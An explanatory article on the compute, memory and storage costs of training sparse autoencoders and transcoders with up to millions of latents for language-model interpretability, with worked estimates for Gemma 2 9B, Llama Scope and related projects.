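# The engineering and cost of training sparse dictionaries with millions of latents

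## What is trained, and what determines its cost?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer. It rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a learned set of thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs mainly on language models. They hope each direction will stand for something a person can name, such as a city, a kind of bug in code or a tone of voice. The directions come from training on billions of examples, and the widest SAEs have as many weights as a mid-sized language model.

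### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the computation in each layer. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and it carries whatever early layers pass on to later ones.

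An activation here means the vector that the model computes for one token at one place in the network. Its length, d, is the model dimension. For example, Google DeepMind's open model Gemma 2 9B has a d of 3,584 and 42 layers (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*). It therefore produces 42 residual-stream vectors for each token, as well as the outputs of all the attention and MLP sublayers.

The individual numbers in these vectors rarely mean anything on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Each direction is a particular mixture of neurons. This works only if few concepts are present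 at a time. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

### The dictionary

Let x be an activation. The SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix with n rows, one for each unit of the hidden layer, and so gives every unit a score. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The second formula, the decoder, adds up the directions that belong to the surviving units, each scaled by its score, to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Each hidden unit is a latent: it has one encoder vector that detects it and one decoder vector that it writes. The learned set of directions is the dictionary, and n is its width. (The letters vary from paper to paper. In some, n stands for the model dimension and M or F for the width.)

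Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases b to reduce the reconstruction loss, the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between the activation and its approximation. With more latents than dimensions, the network could minimize this loss by copying its input and learn nothing of interest, so the method must also limit how many latents are active on each token. Researchers write that number as L0, or as k when they fix it in advance.

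Early SAEs used a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and added a penalty on the size of the remaining scores. The penalty also shrinks genuine activations, a problem that two later rules avoid.

TopK keeps only the k largest scores. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it at OpenAI because it sets L0 directly and needs no sparsity penalty. But it requires a partial sort over all n scores.

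JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains the advantage over a plain ReLU. A latent often gets a slightly positive score even when its concept is absent. Lowering the latent's bias removes these false positives but also shrinks every true activation, whereas a separate threshold removes them without changing the true activations. The loss directly penalizes L0, the number of active latents. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so the method estimates one from tokens whose scores fall close to the threshold. In the paper's experiments on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as faithful as TopK's at equal sparsity, and often slightly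 better, without the sort that TopK requires.

A transcoder has the same two matrices as an SAE, and so the same number of weights, but it is trained to predict an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input. It therefore imitates a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE only describes a state. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the training objective is the only difference. A transcoder does need two stored vectors per token, one for the input and one for the target. Some dictionaries span several layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder as one whose latents contribute to the outputs of all downstream MLPs. A crosscoder trains jointly on activations from several layers or models.

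### Why dictionaries became so wide

Superposition implies more latents than dimensions, but it does not determine how many more. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. By May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, as described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Gao and colleagues then trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. More recently, the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* that it had trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, after collecting activations for 3 billion tokens.

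The main reason for the growth is that large models represent many concepts, most of which come up rarely. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, yet Anthropic's team found latents for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary. Whether a concept got its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents. Gao and colleagues also found that, with k held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

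Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. These dead latents waste memory and compute. In Anthropic's widest run, about 65% were dead, which left roughly 12 million usable latents. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that revives dead latents, and only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens. By that measure, OpenAI's dictionary had more usable latents than Anthropic's, although it was half as wide.

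Open projects have instead spent their budgets on many narrower dictionaries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs for *Gemma Scope*, a suite covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Most of these SAEs have between 16,000 and 131,000 latents. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something similar for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 14 GPUs. They describe the training as computationally expensive even at widths of 16,000 and 65,000 on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

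### Counting the weights

Five quantities mostly determine the training cost. The values on the right are for the widest dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | model dimension | 3,584 |
| n | width, the number of latents | 1,048,576 |
| k, or L0 | latents active on one token | usually tens to a few hundred |
| T | token budget, the number of tokens used for training | 16 billion |
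| N | parameters in the language model | 9.24 billion |

The encoder matrix has n rows of d numbers and the decoder matrix has n columns of d numbers, so an SAE has about 2dn weights. In this example, that is 2 × 3,584 × 1,048,576, or about 7.5 billion weights, which is 81% of the model's parameter count. Biases and thresholds add about 0.03%. With about 1.3 million latents, the SAE would have as many parameters as the model.

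All those weights belong to a dictionary for one place in one of 42 layers. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of this width at three layers, and one dictionary per layer adds up to 22.5 billion weights. The largest dictionary of 2023 had 134 million weights. Anthropic has not published the model dimension of Claude 3 Sonnet, but at Gemma's model dimension, a dictionary with 33.5 million latents would have 240 billion weights.

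### What the hardware has to do

Neural networks run on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that carry out many multiplications at once. Engineers count the work in FLOPs, each a single floating-point addition or multiplication. A forward pass computes a network's output from its input and takes about two FLOPs per weight for each token. A backward pass starts from the loss and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimiser then uses the gradients to update the weights. Training a dictionary takes both passes through the dictionary but only a forward pass through the language model, because the language model's weights stay frozen.

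Besides arithmetic, training is limited by memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Accelerator memory has to hold the weights and the additional values that training keeps for them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which numbers move from that memory to the circuits that multiply them. Suppose a chip can move 3 terabytes and perform 400 trillion FLOPs in a second. The encoder in the example has 3.76 billion weights, which take up 15 gigabytes at 32 bits each. To score the latents for one token, the chip spends 5 milliseconds fetching weights and about 0.02 milliseconds doing arithmetic, so bandwidth is the limit. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, the size that Lieberum and colleagues used, the chip uses the same weights for every token and the arithmetic takes 77 milliseconds, so compute is the limit.

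Goodfire points out that language models process existing text much faster per token than they generate new text. Processing handles many tokens together and is limited by compute, while generation produces one token at a time and is limited by memory bandwidth. Training an SAE requires only processing, provided that the text already exists.

### The separate bills

The first step is harvesting activations, which means running a language model with N parameters over T tokens. The compute required grows with N × T and does not depend on the width of the dictionary. Activations also take up a lot of storage. At 32 bits per number, one residual-stream vector from Gemma 2 9B takes 14 kilobytes, while the corresponding token is a single integer. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes to disk, and moving that much data fast enough to keep the accelerators busy was a separate engineering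 problem.

Training compute is proportional to d × n × T. For a fixed d, Templeton and colleagues likewise give it as proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. In practice, T rises with n. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to reach convergence grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, so doubling n about triples the compute needed to train to convergence.

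Memory is a harder constraint than compute, because training cannot start without enough of it, however long a team is willing to wait. The example's weights take 30 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser normally keeps for each weight bring the total to about 120 gigabytes, before activations. A team has to spread a dictionary of that size over several accelerators or store it in fewer bits.

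Training dictionaries for a whole model multiplies all the work except the forward passes that collect activations, since one pass yields activations for every layer. Gemma Scope has dictionaries at three places in each layer of the two smaller models it covers, and the project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Anthropic's researchers judged in 2024 that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did.

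After training, someone has to find out what the latents mean, and this work grows with n but hardly depends on d. To check individual latents, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each. Doing this for a dictionary of a million latents would take about a billion ratings.

The last expense arises only if someone uses the dictionary to monitor a deployed model. The encoder must then run alongside the model on every token checked, for as long as monitoring continues. In the Gemma example, this adds 3.76 billion weights to hold in memory and multiply through for each monitored layer.

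## How much compute does one dictionary need compared with its model?

One dictionary for one layer usually takes well under 1% of the compute used to train the language model. Whether most of that compute goes to harvesting activations or to training the dictionary depends on the dictionary's width, and a team needs to know which uses more before it can tell where savings are worthwhile.

### The cost per token

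Harvesting activations at a layer requires running the model only up to that layer. If f is the fraction of the model that runs, harvesting takes about 2fN FLOPs per token, at two FLOPs per weight. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also counts two FLOPs per weight. This rule omits the attention scores, which compare each token with earlier ones and require compute that depends on the length of the text, not N. In a mixture-of-experts model, which applies only some of its weights to each token, N should include only those weights. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token.

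A training step for the dictionary involves six multiplications with a d × n matrix. In the forward pass, the encoder scores the latents and the decoder rebuilds the activation. The backward pass computes gradients for the decoder weights, the latents, the encoder weights and the encoder's input. Each multiplication takes 2dn FLOPs per token, for a total of 12dn. The gradient for the encoder's input is needed only if the encoder first subtracts a trainable bias from that input, as it does in Gemma Scope. Without that bias, the total is 10dn. The Adam optimiser adds a few operations per weight, but only once per batch of thousands of tokens, so they add little to the total.

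These figures assume dense arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies by every latent even if its value is zero. (Sparse kernels avoid much of that work.) The total is then

$$\text{FLOPs per token} \approx 2fN + 12dn$$

and the two terms are equal when

$$n = \frac{fN}{6d}$$

Harvesting activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, counting from zero, runs 21 of the model's 42 layers, so f is 0.5. Harvesting and dictionary training then take equal compute at a width of about 215,000 latents, or 194,000 if N leaves out the token-embedding table, which the model reads from without multiplying. Roughly 200,000 is therefore a fair estimate for the middle of this model. The crossover width is about 100,000 at layer 9 and 330,000 at layer 31, since harvesting from a later layer takes more compute. Larger models have higher crossover widths because N grows roughly with the number of layers times d², while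 the formula divides by d only once.

Narrowing a dictionary that is already well below the crossover saves little compute. At 16,384 latents, harvesting activations from the middle of Gemma 2 9B takes 93% of the compute, so halving the width would save less than 4%.

Measurements on smaller projects agree with this. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that a forward pass of Mistral-7B takes longer than the forward and backward passes of the paper's own SAE variant, averaged over 20 runs. The forward pass runs through all 32 layers of the model, although the activations come from layer 8, so some of the compute used for harvesting was avoidable. For a plain SAE on this model, the formula gives a crossover of about 295,000 latents with a full pass and around 80,000 if the pass stops at layer 8.

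*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training an SAE on 300 million tokens took about 3 hours on an Nvidia H100. The same project also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic vectors, with 200 million samples each, which was much faster because there was no language model to run. Those SAEs had only 4,096 latents, and at that width the language model would normally account for nearly all the compute.

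### Two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B

Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens and dictionaries of 1,048,576 latents on 16 billion tokens. The narrower dictionaries are somewhat below the crossover, and the wider ones are far above it. The table gives the estimated compute for a residual-stream dictionary at layer 20.

| | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
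|---|---|---|
| Harvesting, FLOPs per token | 9.2 billion | 9.2 billion |
| Dictionary training, FLOPs per token | 5.6 billion | 45.1 billion |
| Tokens | 8 billion | 16 billion |
| Harvesting, total FLOPs | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Dictionary training, total FLOPs | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Sum | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 8.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Share of the model's training compute | 0.03% | 0.2% |

The last row depends on an estimate of the compute used to train the model itself. Training a network takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. This estimate leaves out the larger teacher model whose predictions Gemma learned to match, so the true shares are a little lower.

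The shares are small mainly because dictionaries train on so few tokens. If D is the number of tokens used to train the language model, then

$$\text{share} \approx \frac{T}{D}\left(\frac{f}{3} + \frac{2dn}{N}\right)$$

The second term in the brackets is the number of weights in the dictionary divided by the number in the model. For the million-latent dictionary it is 0.81, so training the dictionary takes nearly as much compute per token as training the model did. But the dictionary is trained on only one token for every 500 used to train the model.

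The shares were even smaller for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues plot their dictionaries' compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, on an axis from about a billionth to a hundred-thousandth.

The share is not always low. A dictionary with a billion latents, the size Anthropic's team thought necessary for very rare concepts, would have about 780 times as many weights as Gemma 2 9B. Training it densely on 10 billion tokens would take as much compute as training the model, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about ten times in that data.

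### From FLOPs to hours

Lieberum and colleagues published a timing that can be used to check the formula. They processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. They report a utilisation of about 50.8%, which is the fraction of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that went into useful work.

With the model dimension of Gemma 2 9B, 12dn comes to 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs for the batch, or 513 trillion per second. Eight TPUv3 chips have a combined peak of about 984 trillion per second, so the formula implies a utilisation of 52%. Using 10dn instead would imply 43%. The match with 12dn is about as close as can be expected, given that the time is rounded to the nearest millisecond and the peak rate is nominal.

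Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches of this size. At 45 milliseconds per batch, training takes 24 hours. Harvesting the activations on the same chips at the same utilisation would take about 40 more hours. The million-latent dictionary needs eight times the arithmetic per token and twice the tokens, so training it on this hardware would take 16 days. Lieberum and colleagues used newer TPUv5p chips for some of their SAEs, especially the widest.

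Some projects run at less than half of the peak rate. Hu and colleagues trained their dictionaries for a 7-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia A100s for four and a half days. They estimate that the training took 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which implies about 62 trillion FLOPs per second on each chip, or 20% of its peak. A FLOP count gives a lower limit on the training time, and the actual time can be several times longer.

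### A second accounting, with a dictionary at every layer

Hu and colleagues also published a table of training costs for several kinds of dictionary. They assume one dictionary at each of the model's L layers, all trained on the same forward pass. The model therefore has to run in full, so f is 1, and the cost for SAEs or ordinary transcoders becomes

$$2NT + 12Ldn\,T$$

where n is the width at each layer. Their example is a model with 7.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and a model dimension of 3,584, with 380 million training tokens. With about 8,000 latents per layer the total is 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and with 32,000 it is 2.1 × 10¹⁹. Running the model accounts for 61% of the compute in the first case and 28% in the second.

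The single-layer formula puts the crossover for a middle-layer dictionary on this model at about 177,000 latents, but the crossover falls to about 12,600 latents per layer when 28 dictionaries share the forward pass. The per-token rules are the same in both calculations, but the number of dictionaries sharing the pass differs. Training several dictionaries with different sparsity on the same layer has a similar effect, and Lieberum and colleagues did this throughout Gemma Scope.

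The training objective can also increase the compute required. Hu and colleagues designed their transcoder adapters to capture how fine-tuning changed a model's MLP sublayers. Training on reconstruction loss alone requires forward passes through the original and fine-tuned models, but no backward pass through either. The full method also compares the fine-tuned model's final outputs with those of a copy that contains the adapters, which requires backpropagating gradients through the frozen layers.

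The full method takes 14N + 12P FLOPs per token, where P is the number of dictionary weights across all layers. This raises the estimate for 8,000 latents per layer from 1.5 × 10¹⁹ to 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the language model accounts for about 84% of the new total. The usual estimate for an SAE applies only if the loss doesn't depend on anything the model computes after the activation.

### How many tokens a wider dictionary needs

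So far T has been a given, but someone has to choose it. Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so.

Compute-optimal training means choosing the dictionary width and number of training tokens that give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. The run may stop while the loss is still falling, because using the extra compute to train a wider dictionary would lower the loss more. Training to convergence means fixing the width and training until the loss has almost stopped improving.

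Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic took the compute-optimal approach. They varied the number of latents and training steps while holding the other settings fixed, and found that the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of steps. They used this analysis to choose the number of steps for the run with 34 million latents, though they warn that the trend may change with more compute.

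Gao and colleagues consider this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. A language model's loss measures the predictions its users want, but a dictionary's users want the latents, and reconstruction is only a means of getting them. A wider dictionary can also reach a low error more easily, whatever its latents are like. In the extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible direction, but it would reveal no structure. Gao and colleagues recommend a token budget somewhere between the two approaches.

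Training a dictionary to convergence takes a lot of compute, however. In one of the team's experiments, dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on the width and the learning rate (the size of each update). The number of tokens grew approximately as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. The individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the team tried only a few widely spaced learning rates. The largest learning rate that still converged fell as 1/√n, so wider dictionaries also need smaller updates.

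Since the compute per token is proportional to n, training a dictionary to convergence on GPT-4 takes compute proportional to about n^1.65. If the trend holds that far, going from 65,536 latents to 16 million multiplies the tokens by about 37 and the dictionary compute by about 9,400. Harvesting compute also grows by a factor of about 37 because there are more tokens, although the compute per token does not depend on width. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens but did not have enough compute to reach convergence.

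Lieberum and colleagues increased their token budgets more slowly for Gemma Scope. They used 4 billion tokens for 16,384 latents and 16 billion for a million, which is only four times as many tokens for 64 times as many latents. With an exponent of 0.65, they would have used 15 times as many tokens, or 60 billion. Either the widest dictionaries stopped well short of convergence or the narrowest trained for longer than they needed to. We can't tell which from the exponents, because they come from other language models and from TopK dictionaries.

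The number of training tokens cannot grow more slowly than dictionary width indefinitely, because each latent would have fewer and fewer tokens to learn from. If 100 latents are active on each token, the average latent in a million-latent dictionary trained on 16 billion tokens is active about 1.6 million times. If tokens grow as width to the power 0.65, every tenfold increase in width cuts that average by more than half. Gao and colleagues point out that the average would eventually approach zero, so the number of tokens must at some point start growing about as fast as the width.

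### Dead latents

A latent learns from the tokens on which it is active. If it is never in the top k, it receives no gradient, so its weights don't change and it remains inactive. A dense training step still uses 12d FLOPs per token on it.

The share of dead latents rose with width in Templeton and colleagues' three runs, from about 2% in the dictionary with 1 million latents to 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The widest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only 4.3 times as many live ones, about 12 million compared with 2.7 million. Each live latent in the widest dictionary therefore took 2.9 times as much compute to train as it would have with none dead.

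Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents in tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and no countermeasures. Besides starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, they added an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to learn from. It works as follows:

1. Training keeps track of which latents are currently dead.
2. For each token, the dictionary computes its usual reconstruction x̂ and the remaining error, e = x − x̂.
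3. Among the dead latents, the method selects those with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses their decoder vectors to build an approximation ê of that error.
4. The squared distance ‖e − ê‖², multiplied by a small coefficient such as 1/32, joins the main loss.

The auxiliary loss gives dead latents gradients that push them towards reconstructing what the live ones miss. It adds only about 10% to the compute, because the encoder has already computed every latent's score and the additional decoding involves few latents. At large scale the loss very occasionally produced an invalid number, and the team then set it to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

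In OpenAI's largest dictionary, 7% of latents were dead and training took 10% more compute, so each live latent required about 1.2 times the ideal compute, compared with 2.9 times in Anthropic's. This difference cannot all be attributed to the auxiliary loss, because the two runs also used different language models and activation rules. Resetting dead latents during training is another remedy. Gao and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 small had similarly few dead latents after four resets.

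In a more recent method for transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) initialize each encoder vector to the input direction of a neuron in the MLP that the transcoder imitates, with 10% noise, and initialize the decoder to zero. The transcoder reached the same loss sooner than with their standard training and had fewer dead latents.

A live latent may not be well trained. In the same paper, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents for 15,000 steps on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting from random directions. Some latents came to match individual neurons and lost nearly all resemblance to their starting points. Many of the others still partly resembled theirs. Among these others, the median cosine similarity between a trained encoder vector and its random starting point was 0.48, whereas two unrelated directions would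 have a similarity close to zero.

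## Should activations be stored or recomputed?

After a language model computes activations, a team can save them to disk for later training runs, or train the dictionary on them immediately and discard them. Saving them avoids running the language model again, but they take up thousands of times as much space as the text they come from.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, compare the two for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A token takes about 2 bytes. Its activation consists of 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, which makes 8 KB, or 4,096 times as much. (Strictly, Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token, but this hardly changes the comparison.)

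For one site, meaning one place in one layer, the storage needed is

$$\text{bytes} = T \times d \times b$$

where T is the number of tokens, d the model dimension and b the number of bytes per number. Eight billion tokens of Gemma 2 9B at 32 bits take 8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes, or 115 terabytes. That is 104 tebibytes (TiB), the binary unit, and Lieberum and colleagues give about 100 TiB. The tokens themselves would fit in 32 gigabytes at 4 bytes each.

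Storing activations from each additional site of the same dimension takes another 115 terabytes, but a single forward pass produces the activations for all of the sites. Covering more layers therefore raises the cost of storage much faster than the cost of generating the activations.

### Keeping everything on disk

Lieberum and colleagues stored all their activations. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, though the exact ratio depends on the model and the infrastructure. Storing also let them retrain sparse autoencoders at will and vary the sparsity separately from other settings. They would have preferred to recompute if disk space had been capped, fast disks had been unavailable, or they had known every combination of settings in advance.

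The tenfold saving depends heavily on prices. Computing 8 billion activations from layer 20 takes 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 51 hours on a chip that sustains 400 trillion FLOPs per second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour and storage for $20 per terabyte per month, recomputing the activations costs about $100, while storing them for ten days costs about $770. A team renting at those prices should recompute. Storage compares much better for a company that owns its hard drives and uses slower accelerators. On the TPUv3 chips that trained most of Gemma Scope, the same computation would take over 300 chip-hours.

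Stored activations also have to reach the accelerators fast enough. In the timing given earlier for an SAE with 131,072 latents, a batch takes 45 milliseconds, and it contains 59 megabytes of activations. The disks must therefore deliver 1.2 GiB per second, which agrees with the figure of more than 1 GiB per second that Lieberum and colleagues report for one SAE. If the chips sustain F FLOPs per second and a training step takes 12dn FLOPs per token, the required rate is

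$$\text{bytes per second} = \frac{bF}{12n}$$

The required data rate doesn't depend on the model dimension, because longer vectors contain more bytes but take proportionally more arithmetic. The rate falls as the width n grows, so narrow dictionaries are the hardest to keep supplied with activations. At the same utilisation, an SAE with 16,384 latents would need nearly 10 GiB per second, while one with a million latents would need only about 0.15 GiB per second.

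Training several SAEs on one site multiplies the demand on the disks if each job reads the data separately. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this with shared data servers, so that one read could supply every job. Each site had several servers, each responsible for one contiguous slice of the data. A server held a fixed number of batches in memory, sent them to any training job that requested them, and kept replacing the oldest batches with new ones from disk.

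The jobs ran at different speeds because their widths differed and some crashed or lost their machines to other work. Each job therefore kept a record of the batches it had processed, and a server could loop through its data again to supply any batches a slow job had missed. SAEs trained on the same site did not necessarily see the same data, or see it in the same order, but the team thought the gain in efficiency was well worth it.

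### Why the order matters

Activations from the same document tend to resemble one another. He et al. truncated their documents to 1,024 tokens, so a batch of 4,096 activations in reading order would come from about four documents, and each update would bias the dictionary towards their topics.

Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in buckets of about a million. If documents are 1,024 tokens long, a bucket covers roughly 1,000 documents, and a random batch takes about four activations from each document. A bucket from Gemma 2 9B occupies 14 gigabytes, which fits in a server's memory and is about the size of the team's data files. A perfect shuffle would have to move billions of 14-kilobyte vectors around 100 TiB of hard drives. The team suspected that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but did not test this systematically.

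In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) provides some indirect evidence on whether data order matters, using SAEs with 12,288 latents trained on activations from GPT-2 small. Yeung counted a latent as matched if its activations on held-out text correlated above 0.9 with those of a latent in another SAE, and excluded latents active on fewer than one token in a thousand. The share of latents with a match was 23.0% when two SAEs differed in both starting weights and data order, and 23.3% when they differed only in starting weights. Changing the random order therefore made no detectable difference, but both orders were shuffled, so the experiment doesn't show how thorough a shuffle has to be.

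### Recomputing with a small buffer

He et al. trained the Llama Scope dictionaries without saving activations in advance. The language model fills a buffer in memory with activations, the program shuffles them, and the SAE trains on them. When the SAE has used half of the buffer, training pauses while the language model refills the buffer and the program shuffles all of it again. *Breaking the Block* (2025) describes the same cycle for SAEs trained on instruction-tuned models.

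Refilling only half of the buffer mixes documents better than replacing all of it. After each shuffle, every activation in the buffer has an even chance of being used to train the SAE. About half of a document's activations are used in their first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on, for an average of two rounds. This spreads the document's activations over several rounds of training, where they mix with activations from text that arrived before and after it.

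With this method, a single Nvidia A100 is enough to train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model. He and colleagues estimate that saving the activations first would require about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 megabytes per second. A large run would need more storage than that. At 8 KB per activation, 2 terabytes hold only 244 million activations, while the 4 billion tokens used to train the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries would take 33 terabytes.

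Recomputing activations for each training run repeats work. Llama Scope has dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents at each site, and training them separately means generating the same activations twice. At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, generating activations takes about 8 billion FLOPs per token, and training takes 1.6 billion for the narrower dictionary and 6.4 billion for the wider one. Two separate runs need 24 billion FLOPs per token in total, compared with 16 billion if they share activations. The waste grows with the number of runs. Training ten dictionaries of the narrower width, with different sparsity settings, would take four times as much compute if each run generated its own activations as it would if all ten shared them.

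Several dictionaries can use the same activations without saving them to disk if they train at the same time. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a project that trained SAEs for all the layers it studied in one run, from a shuffled buffer of a million tokens. The whole project took 185 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s. This approach requires choosing all the settings beforehand and keeping every dictionary in memory at once. If one dictionary's settings are wrong, retraining it requires running the language model again.

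### How many uses pay for a cache?

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) measured both methods in its open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. Reading saved activations was faster than computing them, but building the cache took extra time once, to write them to disk. How many times the activations must be used before caching saves time overall depends on how many machines build the cache in parallel.

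A simple calculation shows why. Let computing an activation take time g, writing it w and reading it back r. Using it R times takes Rg if the model recomputes it each time, and (g + w)/p + Rr if p machines build a cache first. The two are equal at

$$R = \frac{g+w}{p\,(g-r)}$$

Suppose writing activations takes as long as computing them, and reading them takes a tenth as long. With one machine, the break-even number of uses, R, is 2.2, so the cache saves time from the third use onwards. With three machines, R is below 1, so the cache is faster even for a single use. This saves only elapsed time, because three machines do the same total work as one. In machine-hours, the break-even point remains 2.2 uses.

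Activations can be reused within a single training run as well as across dictionaries, so a third option is to store a small sample and replay it. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested how small the sample can be. They trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with a fixed number of training tokens and varied how many of them were unique. The runs ranged from using only new activations to making 128 passes over the same small set.

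They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in held-out activations that the SAE reproduces. It rose quickly as the sample grew, then levelled off. The table shows their runs of 1.28 billion training tokens, for which storing every activation would take 9.54 TiB. The third column gives the smallest sample they tested that came within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. The last column gives the compute saved, calculated from their formula and the FLOP counts in the previous section.

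| Latents | Best explained variance | Unique activations needed | Storage | Compute saved against all-new activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | 20 million | 153 GiB | 9.5 times |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 40 million | 305 GiB | 5.2 times |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 80 million | 610 GiB | 3.0 times |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 1.9 times |

The formula compares generating T new activations with generating U of them and replaying those:

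$$\frac{T\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + T\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

Here C_gen and C_SAE are the compute per token needed to harvest activations and to train the dictionary. Replay doesn't reduce C_SAE, so it saves a smaller share of the total compute on wider dictionaries. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times, so the real savings may be smaller.

To describe how repeated data loses value, they treat the sample as equivalent to a certain number of new activations:

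$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that determines how soon repeats stop helping. A few repeats help nearly as much as new data, but no number of repeats can raise the effective count above U(1 + R*). Doubling the width multiplies R* by about 0.69, so each repeat helps a wider dictionary less.

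The required sample was also proportional to width, at about 1,200 activations per latent. At that rate, a dictionary with a million latents would need 1.28 billion unique activations, about a twelfth of the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used at that width. This estimate extrapolates to eight times the width of the widest dictionary in the experiments, and each configuration in the main grid was trained only once.

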